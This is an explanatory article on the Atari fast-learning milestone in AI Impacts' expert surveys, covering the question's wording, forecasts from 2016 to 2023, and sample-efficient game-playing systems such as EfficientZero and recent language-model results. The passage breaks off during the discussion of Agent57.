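# The Atari milestone in AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI

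## What the survey asked

The Atari milestone is a forecasting question about how fast an AI system can learn, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The question is when AI could outperform human novices on half of Atari video games after only 20 minutes of practice. By 2016, AI systems already played many of these games well, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

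The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 responses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The best-known questions concern machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Atari milestone comes from a separate list of narrow tasks, which had 32 entries in 2016 and 39 in 2023. Each respondent received four randomly chosen tasks. Respondents expected AI to achieve many of the narrow tasks within a decade, so these forecasts offer an early check on how well AI researchers predict progress.

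### The task and the meaning of "feasible"

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full text of the milestone under the short name "Atari fifty". The system must "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games" with "only 20 minutes of training play time" and "no game specific knowledge". The 2023 survey used the same wording.

Half the respondents estimated how many years would pass before the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). The survey team told both groups to count a task as feasible if any top lab, with all its resources, would need under a year to build a system that does it, and to disregard whether a lab would want to.

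This definition sets a lower bar than requiring a demonstration would. A published system that meets the milestone shows that the task is feasible, and probably that it became feasible some months earlier. The lack of such a system is much weaker evidence that the task is infeasible, because perhaps nobody with the resources wanted to try.

Respondents also read a short note with background on the original deep Q-network, a game-playing system from 2015, which outperformed professional game testers on 47% of games but trained on hundreds of hours of play. The 2023 questionnaire still included this note, although the result was eight years old by then.

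### How the deep Q-network learns

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in February 2015, describes the system in the note. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained it on 49 emulated games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. Its input was the picture on the screen and the score.

1. Software shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, so that the input carries information about movement.
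2. A neural network turns this input into one number for each available action. The number estimates how many points are still to come if the system takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Points further off count for slightly less.
3. The system usually takes the action with the highest number, and now and then picks one at random in order to try something new.
4. It stores a record of the step: the screen, the action, the change in score and the next screen. The memory holds the latest million steps.
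5. It draws 32 stored records at random and works out a target for each: the points the action earned, plus the estimate for the best action on the next screen. It then adjusts the network a little to bring the old estimate nearer the target.

The target is *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), where *r* is the change in score, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the network's estimate for action *a′* on the next screen *s′*, and *γ* is a discount of 0.99. If an action earned 1 point and the highest estimate for the next screen is 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network's estimate for the action was 8, the adjustment raises it slightly.

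The procedure is general but slow. The network starts with random settings and must learn from the score alone which patches of pixels matter. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) contrasts this with a person who starts playing Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, already knowing how a ball bounces off a wall. Mnih and colleagues also trained a new network for each game, so nothing learned in one carried over to the next.

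The updates add to the delay because each one passes information about a reward back by only a single step, so a move that earns a reward many seconds later needs many updates before its number rises. Where points are rare, the system must first find some by chance. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) use the example of Frostbite, in which the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo. The game awards points for each useful hop. Without those points, they note, the system would have to act at random until it happened to finish an igloo.

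The deep Q-network made 50 million decisions while training on each game, each lasting four frames. Lake and colleagues, whom the survey's note cites for the training time, convert this to 200 million frames, or about 924 hours. The human tester in the deep Q-network study practiced each game for about two hours.

### Sample efficiency and the 20-minute allowance

Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given amount of experience, measured here in minutes of play. If two systems reach the same score but one needs a hundred times as much play, that one is far less sample-efficient. Lake and colleagues describe an improved deep Q-network that had low sample efficiency on Frostbite. It reached about 46% of the tester's score after 231 hours, 19% after 116 hours, and less than 3.5% after two hours. Random play earns about 1.5%.

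The Atari milestone tests sample efficiency. In their paper on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues cite it as their example of a task that implies substantial progress in sample efficiency.

The milestone allows 20 minutes of training play, which is 72,000 frames at the Atari emulator's 60 frames a second. A system that acts on every fourth frame, as the deep Q-network did, gets only 18,000 decisions. The deep Q-network trained for nearly 2,800 times as long. It started by choosing every action at random, and the random share fell to a tenth over the first million frames, so after 20 minutes it would still have been choosing more than nine actions in ten at random. Even Atari 100k, a later benchmark for fast learning, allows more than five times as many decisions as the milestone does.

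### The tester behind the usual scores

Atari games score on wildly different scales, and researchers usually report a human-normalised score instead of raw points. Mnih and colleagues define it as

100 × (system's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score).

Random play thus scores 0% and the professional tester 100%. For Frostbite, Lake and colleagues report 66.4 points for random play and 4,335 for the tester. A system that scores 1,000 points gets 100 × (1,000 − 66.4) ÷ (4,335 − 66.4), or about 22%, and one that scores 6,000 gets 139%.

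The 100% mark is one professional games tester's average score on each game. Mnih and colleagues had the tester practise each game for about two hours, then averaged the scores from around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the machine, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. Lake and colleagues think the tester probably already knew some of the games.

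The professional tester was more than a novice, with two hours on each game, six times the milestone's allowance, and any skill carried over from other games. But the tester was not a champion either. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, looked up high scores online for a few of the games and found better ones, though the five-minute limit may account for some of the gap. A human-normalised score compares a system with this particular player, so a system at 60% may or may not beat a beginner. Only beginners' scores on the same games can show whether it does.

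The 47% in the survey's note uses the same measure and corresponds to the 23 of 49 games in which the deep Q-network outscored the tester. Mnih and colleagues' main figure is 29 games, because they counted any score above 75% of the tester's level as broadly comparable. Neither figure involves novices, so a respondent who wanted to know how far AI was from the milestone in 2016 got a comparison that differed from the milestone in both the kind of player and the amount of practice.

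### What the wording leaves open

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the survey team told respondents to expect the whole questionnaire to take about 12 minutes and asked for their best guesses. Few respondents are likely to have worked out exactly what would count as success, though several details of that definition would change the answer.

The 20 minutes clearly apply to the machine, but the question leaves unclear whether the novice also practises for 20 minutes or plays without practice. The difference could be large, since Lake and colleagues observe that people grasp the basics of Frostbite within a few minutes, and faster still if they first watch an expert. Giving both players 20 minutes is the fairer test of learning speed and seems the more natural reading, but it is also harder for the machine. The question also leaves open how many novices to test and whether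 the machine must beat their average or their best.

The set of games is less of a problem than it looks. Mnih and colleagues used 49, later researchers settled on 57, and Atari 2600 titles run to several hundred. Grace discussed this for the survey's other Atari question, after DeepMind's Agent57 system had passed the human baseline on all 57. Fifty of those games were drawn at random from the 123 that met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode, and she saw no reason why the conditions would favour easy games. This is more reassuring for the present question than for the other one, because a random sample gives a good estimate of whether a system beats novices on half of all games, whereas a claim about every game can fail on a single title outside the sample. A hand-picked set that leaves out the hard games, however, raises the percentage.

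"No game specific knowledge" is the phrase most likely to cause a dispute. It clearly rules out a system with the rules of Frostbite written into it, but it is unclear whether it rules out pretraining, meaning practice on other material before the 20 minutes begin. This ambiguity mattered little in 2016 because networks gained only modestly from reusing what they had learned on other Atari games, as Lake and colleagues reported at the time. It matters far more for a model trained on a large share of the public web, whose training text probably includes guides to the games in the test.

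The milestone is probably best read as allowing general knowledge but not knowledge of the tested game. Human novices have years of experience with objects, goals and other games, and Lake and colleagues argue that people learn fast because they never start from scratch. Denying the machine any equivalent would change the contest. Even the deep Q-network did not meet the strictest standard, because its designers chose its settings by testing them on five of the 49 games.

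The last gap is whether the twenty-minute limit applies to computation as well as play. An emulator can be paused between moves for any length of time, so a limit on play need not limit computation. The deep Q-network replayed each stored frame about eight times on average. A later system could reuse the same 72,000 frames thousands of times, or use them to build a simulation of the game and practise in that. "Training play time" most naturally means time in the game, which would allow all this. A respondent who pictured a person and a machine starting together and training for the same twenty minutes of real time would have had a much harder task in mind and should have given later dates.

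### Two companion tasks

Two other tasks on the list are easy to confuse with the Atari milestone. One is the professional-tester milestone, the survey's second question about Atari, and the other involves a randomly chosen computer game.

| | Atari milestone | Professional-tester milestone | Random-game task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Outperform novices | Outperform professional game testers | Play about as well as a novice |
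| Games | 50% of Atari games | All Atari games | A randomly selected computer game, difficult ones included |
| Practice on the game | 20 minutes | No limit stated | Less than 10 minutes |
| Prior knowledge | No game-specific knowledge | No game-specific knowledge | May train on other games |

The professional-tester milestone is about how well a system eventually plays. AI Impacts' description mentions Frostbite as a game that requires planning and had been difficult for deep Q-networks. A system could meet this milestone after months of practice and still fail the Atari milestone, while a quick learner that never got past the level of a decent amateur could meet only the Atari milestone. A report of superhuman Atari play is therefore not direct evidence on the 20-minute question unless it includes the practice time.

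The random-game task is closer to the Atari milestone because it also limits practice. It allows half as much time and covers any computer game, including ones far more complicated than Atari's, but the system only has to match the novice. It also explicitly lets the system train on other games, which the Atari milestone doesn't address. Respondents are unlikely to have inferred from this difference that the Atari milestone bans such training, because few would have seen both tasks. Each respondent's four tasks were drawn at random from 32, so only about one in ten of those who saw the Atari milestone in 2016 would also have seen the random-game task.

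## What researchers forecast in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Each respondent saw only four tasks, so far fewer people forecast the Atari milestone than took the surveys. In 2016, only 33 people answered the Atari question.

| Round | Dates | Who received it | Responses | Answers on the Atari milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 1,634 authors from two 2015 conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 352 (21%) | 33 |
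| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | A random half of the 2021 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | About 70 to 90 (estimate) |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 2022 authors at six venues, with 18,459 working email addresses | 2,778 (15%) | About 250 |

The 2022 estimate assumes that each respondent received four of the 32 tasks. About 92 of the 738 respondents would then have seen the Atari task, but only 536 finished the survey. The 2023 figure is Grace and colleagues' approximate count of answers per task.

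Few of the respondents are likely to have worked on Atari. They were machine learning researchers of all kinds, and the 2023 invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Adding four venues in 2023 made almost no difference to this question, since respondents from the new venues and from the original two gave 50% dates within 0.13 years of each other. For the professional-tester milestone the gap was 4.5 years, so a single task's date can be unstable even with about 250 answers.

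The October 2023 answers appear to be the latest. The web page for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, last edited in July 2025, mentions no later round.

### Two framings, two forecasts

AI Impacts reports the median answers from 2016 separately for each framing.

| Framing | Median answers in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% chance after 2 years, 50% after 5 years, 90% after 10 years |
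| Fixed years | 40% chance within 10 years, 75% within 20 years, 95% within 50 years |

The two sets of answers contradict each other. The median answers imply a 90% chance of reaching the milestone by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, in one framing and a 40% chance in the other. Respondents were randomly assigned to a framing, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap, although with 33 answers each group had only about 16 people.

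Grace and colleagues found framing effects in all their prediction questions in 2016, and asking about fixed years generally produced later dates than asking about fixed probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years when asked about fixed probabilities, and within 34 years when asked about fixed years. One possible reason is that respondents take a timescale from the question. Someone asked for the chances at 10, 20 and 50 years may leave room for the probability to rise across all three, while someone asked for a number of years can choose a small one.

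The framing even changed which Atari task respondents expected sooner. With fixed probabilities, the median respondent gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance within five years and the professional-tester milestone a 50% chance within ten. With fixed years, respondents gave the professional-tester milestone the higher chance of arriving within ten years, at 50% compared with 40% for the Atari milestone.

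Nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts. The survey team therefore gave them equal weight, which is reasonable but hides the disagreement.

### How the survey combines the answers

The aggregate forecast turns everyone's answers into one curve:

1. Each respondent's three answers become three points on a graph of probability against time. Someone who answered 2, 5 and 10 years has points at 10%, 50% and 90%.
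2. A program finds the gamma curve that passes closest to the three points, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible. A gamma curve starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers define it: the shape, which controls how slowly the climb begins, and the scale, which stretches the curve over a shorter or longer time.
3. For each future date, the program averages the probabilities on all the respondents' curves, whichever framing they come from.
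4. The headline date is the point where this average reaches 50%.

In 2016, the midpoint of the averaged curve for the Atari milestone was 6.6 years away, or about January 2023. Grace and colleagues call this figure a median, but it is not the median of people's answers, which was five years under fixed probabilities.

The published medians are enough to show roughly how the method gets there. What follows is an illustration and not the survey's own calculation, which fits a separate curve to each person. A gamma curve with shape 3 and scale 1.87 fits the fixed-probabilities medians closely. Its formula is

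*F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/1.87

and *t* is the number of years from the survey. After five years, *x* is 2.67 and *F* is 50%. A curve with shape 1.5 and scale 10 roughly fits the fixed-years medians, giving 43%, 74% and 98% where the respondents gave 40%, 75% and 95%.

| Years from mid-2016 | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
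| 2 | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| 6.9 | 71% | 29% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 43% | 66% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 74% | 87% |

The average reaches 50% after about 6.9 years, close to the published 6.6. That midpoint is much nearer to the fixed-probabilities curve's 5 years than to the fixed-years curve's 11.8, because the fixed-probabilities curve rises steeply in the early years.

The average 2016 forecast also covers a wide range of dates. Its midpoint is January 2023, but it gives about a one-in-three chance that the milestone would still be infeasible in mid-2026, and the probability of feasibility does not reach 90% until about 2039.

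### The forecasts of 2022 and 2023

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept the wording of the Atari milestone. The median respondent again gave it a 50% chance of being reached within about five years, now by 2027, according to the essayist Scott Alexander, who compared the first two rounds task by task in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The date he gives from the 2016 survey, 2021, matches that survey's fixed-probabilities median, so his date from the 2022 survey presumably comes from the same framing.

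Grace and colleagues plot the aggregate dates for the Atari milestone from the 2022 and 2023 surveys but do not give the figures. The 2023 date was probably 2028 or a little earlier, because their chart of tasks in date order places the milestone just before fine-tuning a language model, for which they report at least an even chance by 2028. The 2022 date was probably similar, because the milestone is near the bottom of a chart that ranks tasks by how much earlier their dates became between the two surveys. The date may even have moved slightly later, as it did for 11 of the 32 repeated tasks. The average task moved one year earlier.

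Grace and colleagues also tested whether the answers had changed, using Yuen's test. It compares two averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends, so a few answers of "never" or "in a thousand years" don't dominate the result. For the Atari milestone, the average time to a 50% chance was 1.6 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% interval from 0.37 years longer to 3.56 years shorter (*p* = 0.10). Chance alone could plausibly produce a difference of that size.

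The test covers only the fixed-probabilities framing, and it appears to compare years from the survey rather than calendar dates. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so the wait would have shrunk by 1.2 years even if respondents had kept the same date in mind. A reduction of 1.6 years therefore makes the expected date only about five months earlier.

### Does the milestone always look five years away?

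In 2016 the median respondent expected an even chance of reaching the Atari milestone by 2021. Six years later, in 2022, that date had moved by six years to 2027. Alexander suggests that respondents without a detailed model of a problem choose a number of years that sounds right. A short wait indicates an easy task and a long one a hard task, and the same number means the same thing in any year. Such forecasts look good if the task happens to be achieved on schedule, but poor if the survey is repeated later.

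He tested this by measuring how far each task's forecast date moved between 2016 and 2022. A date that people believed in would not change unless they learned something new, whereas a date that was always the same number of years away would move six years later. The median shift across the 32 tasks was three years, halfway between the two. The Atari milestone is therefore one of the clearest cases of the pattern he describes, but not a typical one. The professional-tester milestone moved by only one year, because its median forecast fell from ten years away to five.

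Rough guessing seems to have been common. In the 2016 fixed-probabilities answers, the median wait for a 50% chance was exactly five or ten years for 19 of the 32 tasks. But rounding also makes the Atari result weaker evidence than it seems. If most people answer in multiples of five, the median can stay at five while their views shift by a year or two. The 2016 median also came from only about 16 people, so a few different answers could have moved it. Among 32 tasks, a few would probably show a shift of exactly six years by chance.

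The 2016 and 2022 respondents were also largely different people. Alexander counts about 45 repeat respondents among some 740 in 2022. The unchanged figure therefore doesn't show that individuals postponed their own predictions. The two groups gave the same answer six years apart, which could reflect a shared habit or a coincidence.

Slow progress is a more interesting alternative, because a sensible forecaster should push a date back when an expected advance fails to arrive. The curves from the worked example show by how much. Suppose someone held the fixed-probabilities view in 2016 and believed in mid-2022 that the task was still infeasible. Their 2016 curve gave a 38% chance of a wait longer than six years, and this chance falls by half, to 19%, at 8.2 years. Their new forecast should then have been a 50% chance within just over two more years, rather than five.

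The averaged curve gives a different answer. It put a 57% chance on a wait of more than six years, and half of that probability falls after about year 11.5. Someone who started from this forecast should have said in 2022 that an even chance of success was still about five and a half years away. Six years without success would have made the slower, fixed-years curve more credible. An unchanged distance can therefore result from careful updating as well as careless guessing, if the forecaster was uncertain enough to begin with. This defence works less well for the group that Alexander measured, whose median answers implied little chance of a long delay.

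The survey's design may also have kept the answers from changing. The 2022 questionnaire kept the background note on the deep Q-network, so a respondent who did not follow the field could easily have taken a 2015 system as the current state of the art. The survey team also kept every task from 2016, including some that AI had arguably already achieved. A respondent who assumes that the list contains only unsolved problems will give a future date even for a task that AI has already achieved.

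Alexander finds that this second problem cannot explain everything. He gives the example of poker, where an AI system called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, yet the median forecast in the 2022 survey for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents might have misread that as a trick question. But he also points to five tasks that AI had not yet achieved when people answered the survey. The median forecasts for these were between four and ten years, but according to the judges he relied on, ChatGPT achieved all five about three months after the survey closed.

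The constant-distance account probably explains part of the Atari result, since rough guesses and an unchanged prompt would both tend to produce the same number of years in each survey. The 2023 survey is only a weak test of this. The wait would have stayed the same between 2022 and 2023 if the distance were constant, and fallen by 1.2 years if the date were fixed. It fell by 1.6 years, which is closer to the fixed-date figure, but the 95% interval includes both values.

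## How much people and AI systems learn from short play

People who have never played an Atari game can become good at it within 15 minutes. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) measured this on four games in *Human Learning in Atari*. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked each to play an unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes. Players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and spacebar, and had to work out the rest. Each earned $2, plus up to $2 more for scoring well. Frostbite had 71 players, Venture 18, and Amidar and Stargunner 19 each. The researchers chose Frostbite and Venture because people do better at them than a fully trained, improved deep Q-network, and the other two because people do worse.

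Players did better than random play within the first minute. On every game except Amidar, they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. On all four games, they needed only a few minutes to pass the score that the improved deep Q-network reached after 115 hours.

The learning curves somewhat overstate how well the players did compared with the tester, because they show each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. A beginner's average after 15 or 20 minutes is probably lower than the curves show. On Frostbite, players averaged 356 points in their first game, or 7% on the human-normalised scale. After about five minutes, they were scoring around 1,000 points, or 22%.

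### What beginners bring to a game

Tsividis and colleagues also changed what new Frostbite players saw or knew before they started.

| Condition | Players | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 |
| Read the instruction manual first | 72 | 1,848 |
| Watched a good player for 86 seconds first | 72 | 1,144 |

Blurring the birds, fish, crabs and clams made no significant difference, so players gained little from recognising them. Learning what the objects do in this game helped a lot, and reading a short manual raised players' first score fivefold. Tsividis and colleagues take this to suggest that people quickly form a theory of how the game works and use it to plan.

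The blurring was mild, though, and left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable. More general expectations matter a lot. When researchers took a different game and removed some of the cues people normally rely on, such as objects standing out and similar-looking things behaving alike, the time players needed to finish rose from 2 minutes to over 20.

Four games are too few to show what a novice scores across Atari, and no larger collection of beginners' scores seems to exist. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) covers 20 games, but it records where people looked and which actions they took, for research on attention and imitation. Scores from experienced players are a poor substitute because they vary so much. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind's first paper on the deep Q-network, an expert's median score at Pong after about two hours of play was −3, a three-point loss.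 *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and other recent papers use a professional's score of 14.6.

Standard learning algorithms still learn far more slowly than people. *PlayTrain* (2026) compares two of them with people who played eight new games for 100 seconds each. On six games, at least one algorithm eventually matched the average person, but this took a million steps on one game and 81 million on another. Neither matched people on the other two games.

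### Two hours of practice: Atari 100k

Systems designed for sample efficiency do much better. Researchers usually test them on Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames, so the system gets 400,000 frames, or about 1 hour 51 minutes of play, per game. This is close to the two hours that the professional tester had, and 5.6 times the milestone's allowance.

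The 26 games in Atari 100k are easier for AI than a random sample would be. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that they do not require advanced exploration or memory. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) uses seven Atari games in which rare points make exploration hard. Atari 100k includes only two of them, Freeway and Private Eye, and leaves out Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Venture. The beginners in the 2017 experiment reached the tester's level at Venture within 15 minutes, so the benchmark omits at least one game on which people have a large advantage.

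### How EfficientZero learns

EfficientZero was the first system to beat the tester's scores on average within the Atari 100k limit. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, built it on MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict a game and then plans by looking ahead. It plays as follows:

1. A neural network turns four recent screens into a compact set of numbers, the state, which describes the current situation.
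2. A second network, the learned model, takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the points earned. It works as a rough simulator of the game.
3. Before each move, the system runs 50 simulations of possible futures in this model. This is Monte Carlo tree search. It concentrates on actions that have looked good so far, while giving neglected ones an occasional try.
4. The system chooses its move according to how often the search tried each action, and stores what happens.
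5. It trains its networks on the stored play. They learn to predict the points, the long-run value of each situation and the choices that the search made. Better predictions make the next search better, and so on.

MuZero plays well after training on billions of frames but poorly after only 400,000, when its median score in Ye and colleagues' tests was 23%. One reason is that it trains its simulator only on points, values and choices of action. These are few numbers to learn from, and in many games most steps earn no points.

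EfficientZero adds another source of feedback. After each real move, it compares the state that its learned model predicted with the state that the first network computes from the actual screen. Training tries to reduce an added penalty, called a loss, that grows with the difference between the two. The system therefore gets hundreds of numbers as feedback from every step, whether or not it scores.

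Ye and colleagues made two other changes. EfficientZero predicts the total points over the next few steps, because it is easier to predict that a player will miss the ball in Pong than the exact frame in which the point is lost. It also searches again from old situations with its latest networks, which keeps its estimates current when it learns from old play.

The added loss improved scores the most. Without it, the mean score across the 26 games fell from 194% to 88% and the median from 109% to 34%. Removing either of the other changes lowered the mean to about 148%.

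The training takes a lot of computation. Running it for 100,000 steps on one game took seven hours on four graphics processors, several times as long as the play itself.

### Results game by game

EfficientZero had a mean score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, and it beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games. The original deep Q-network had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

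A system can have a high mean score and still fail on many games. For example, a system that scores 640%, 110%, 40% and 10% on four games has a mean of 200% but loses to the tester on two of them. Breakout alone contributes 55 of the 194 percentage points in EfficientZero's mean. The median is more informative here, but it depends on the two middle games, Pong at 116% and Q\*bert at 102%.

The table compares EfficientZero with MeanQ-BBF, which Feigenbaum and colleagues published in November 2026. The percentages come from the average game scores in the two papers.

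| Game | EfficientZero (2021) | MeanQ-BBF (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,432% | 638% |
| Demon Attack | 707% | 917% |
| Boxing | 438% | 704% |
| Krull | 381% | 530% |
| Asterix | 306% | 32% |
| Crazy Climber | 292% | 214% |
| Road Runner | 226% | 368% |
| Assault | 200% | 425% |
| James Bond | 178% | 461% |
| Up'n Down | 150% | 180% |
| Gopher | 139% | 25% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 137% | 60% |
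| Pong | 116% | 105% |
| Q\*bert | 102% | 26% |
| Freeway | 74% | 75% |
| Bank Heist | 46% | 99% |
| Battle Zone | 33% | 67% |
| Hero | 28% | 15% |
| Kangaroo | 23% | 82% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15% | 25% |
| Alien | 8% | 15% |
| Amidar | 8% | 16% |
| Frostbite | 5% | 44% |
| Chopper Command | 5% | 77% |
| Seaquest | 2% | 3% |
| Private Eye | 0% | 0% |

MeanQ-BBF has the higher mean, at about 200%, but beats the tester on only ten games, all of which EfficientZero also wins. It does better than EfficientZero on most of the games that both lose. On Frostbite, EfficientZero still learned far more slowly than people. After nearly two hours of play it averaged 296 points, fewer than the 356 that people averaged in their first game.

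### Progress from 2019 to 2026

The same measures give a short history of the benchmark.

| System | Mean | Median | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe (2019) | 44% | 14% | 2 of 26 |
| SPR (2021) | 70% | 42% | 7 of 26 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 194% | 109% | 14 of 26 |
| BBF (2023), rerun in 2026 | 197% | 73% | 9 of 26 |
| MeanQ-BBF (2026) | 200% | 76% | 10 of 26 |

SimPLe learned to predict the game's future screens and trained on play simulated from those predictions. SPR did not plan, but it trained its network to predict its own internal representations of later game states. BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, combined this kind of prediction with a larger network and periodic partial resets, which stop the network from fitting its early experience too closely.

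MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of five BBF-sized networks to reduce noise. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that its interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all scores) was 96%, compared with 84% for BBF. These figures probably understate both systems, because they saved computation by training the networks on stored play only a quarter as often as in BBF's best version.

The newest system is not necessarily the best. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names as the record holder a successor of EfficientZero, described in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), which also searches before every move. Other recent work has aimed at breadth or economy. Most agents start afresh for each game, but the system in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) learns all 26 games with a single model and has a human-normalised score of 110%.

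### The first 20 minutes

No published table appears to give scores across these games after 18,000 to 20,000 steps, the amount of play the milestone allows. Some papers do include learning curves as graphs. Ye and colleagues show one for each game, and more recent examples are in *From Observations to Events* (2026) and *NASDAQ* (2026). Ye and colleagues also have a table with an entry for 20,000 steps, but it reports errors in the system's estimates on Up'n Down, not scores.

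Even exact numbers from these curves would be imperfect evidence, because EfficientZero's settings are designed for a run of 100,000 steps. It chooses moves more randomly in the first half of training, then less randomly after the halfway point and less again after the three-quarter point. At 18,000 steps it is still exploring heavily, so a version tuned for 20 minutes might do better.

Dividing the two-hour scores by 5.6 would not work either, because a system may score almost nothing until it discovers how to get points and then improve quickly, or it may learn the basics early and level off. The learning curve probably differs from game to game.

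### Language models in unfamiliar games

Unlike all the Atari 100k systems described above, which start with little or no knowledge of the world, large language models start with a great deal. In 2026 they became very good at learning one kind of unfamiliar game.

The evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes on its first attempt with a human baseline and squares the ratio (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 25% for it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

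By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, while the adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100% with the adapted setup.

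These models also learned quickly. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who each tried about nine games in 90 minutes, or ten minutes a game. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the milestone than Atari 100k is in that it compares AI with ordinary people playing a game for the first time. The baseline is a little strict, because it is the median only among people who completed the level.

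The games in ARC-AGI-3 are very different from Atari's. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so success does not depend on timing or on following fast objects. The score also counts actions, not minutes of play. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that a pretrained model can work out new rules from little experience, but weak evidence that it can play an action game.

Vision seems to have caused much of the difficulty for earlier models. *DiG-bench* (2026) presents text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, with the logic kept as similar as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people.

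GPT-4o showed the same weakness in Atari tests, where it often understood what to do but carried it out badly. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, it played seven games that are hard to explore, without any training on them. On Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or beat a conventional agent that had practiced for hundreds of thousands of steps.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time, and the emulator paused while the model chose its moves. The models received the rules and controls in advance. Conventional agents trained on the individual games still came first on 14 of the 16 games that allowed a comparison.

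Another AI model separately checked 300 turns and found 106 mistakes. Of these, 41 came from misjudging how things were moving or where they were heading, and only one came from misunderstanding the rules. More experience did not reliably help. When the researchers gave models the whole history of play, some older Gemini models did no better, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often stopped acting in Breakout.

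AtariBench provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, because Fu and colleagues did not test them. On a set of questions about the direction of moving objects, the best model they tested answered 74% correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used only to judge mistakes, answered 93% correctly. Unlike the milestone, the benchmark also has no human beginners for comparison, gives the model game-specific instructions, and is too short to show what a model could learn in 20 minutes.

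A language model can avoid the need for fast reactions by writing a program that plays the game. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model repeatedly improves such a program using records of its play. At Pong, this method reached the maximum score of 21 after 43 minutes of training, while a deep Q-network took ten hours to reach 20. The 43 minutes are elapsed time, including the language model's computation, so they are not directly comparable with the milestone's 20 minutes of play. The programs worked from the positions of objects instead of raw pictures, and the researchers supplied some general guidance about how to play. They tested the method only on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

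## Whether the milestone was reached and how the forecasts scored

The first Atari task that anyone declared achieved was the professional-tester milestone. At the end of March 2020, DeepMind (2020) announced Agent57, a system that beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. Grace, who ran the survey, published an assessment the next day. She went through four questions:

1. Did Agent57 beat professional game testers? For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from the professional tester in the deep Q-network study. She was less sure about the other games but assumed a similar standard.
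2. Did it do so without game-specific knowledge? She thought so, on any likely meaning of the phrase, but asked to hear from people who knew the technical details better.
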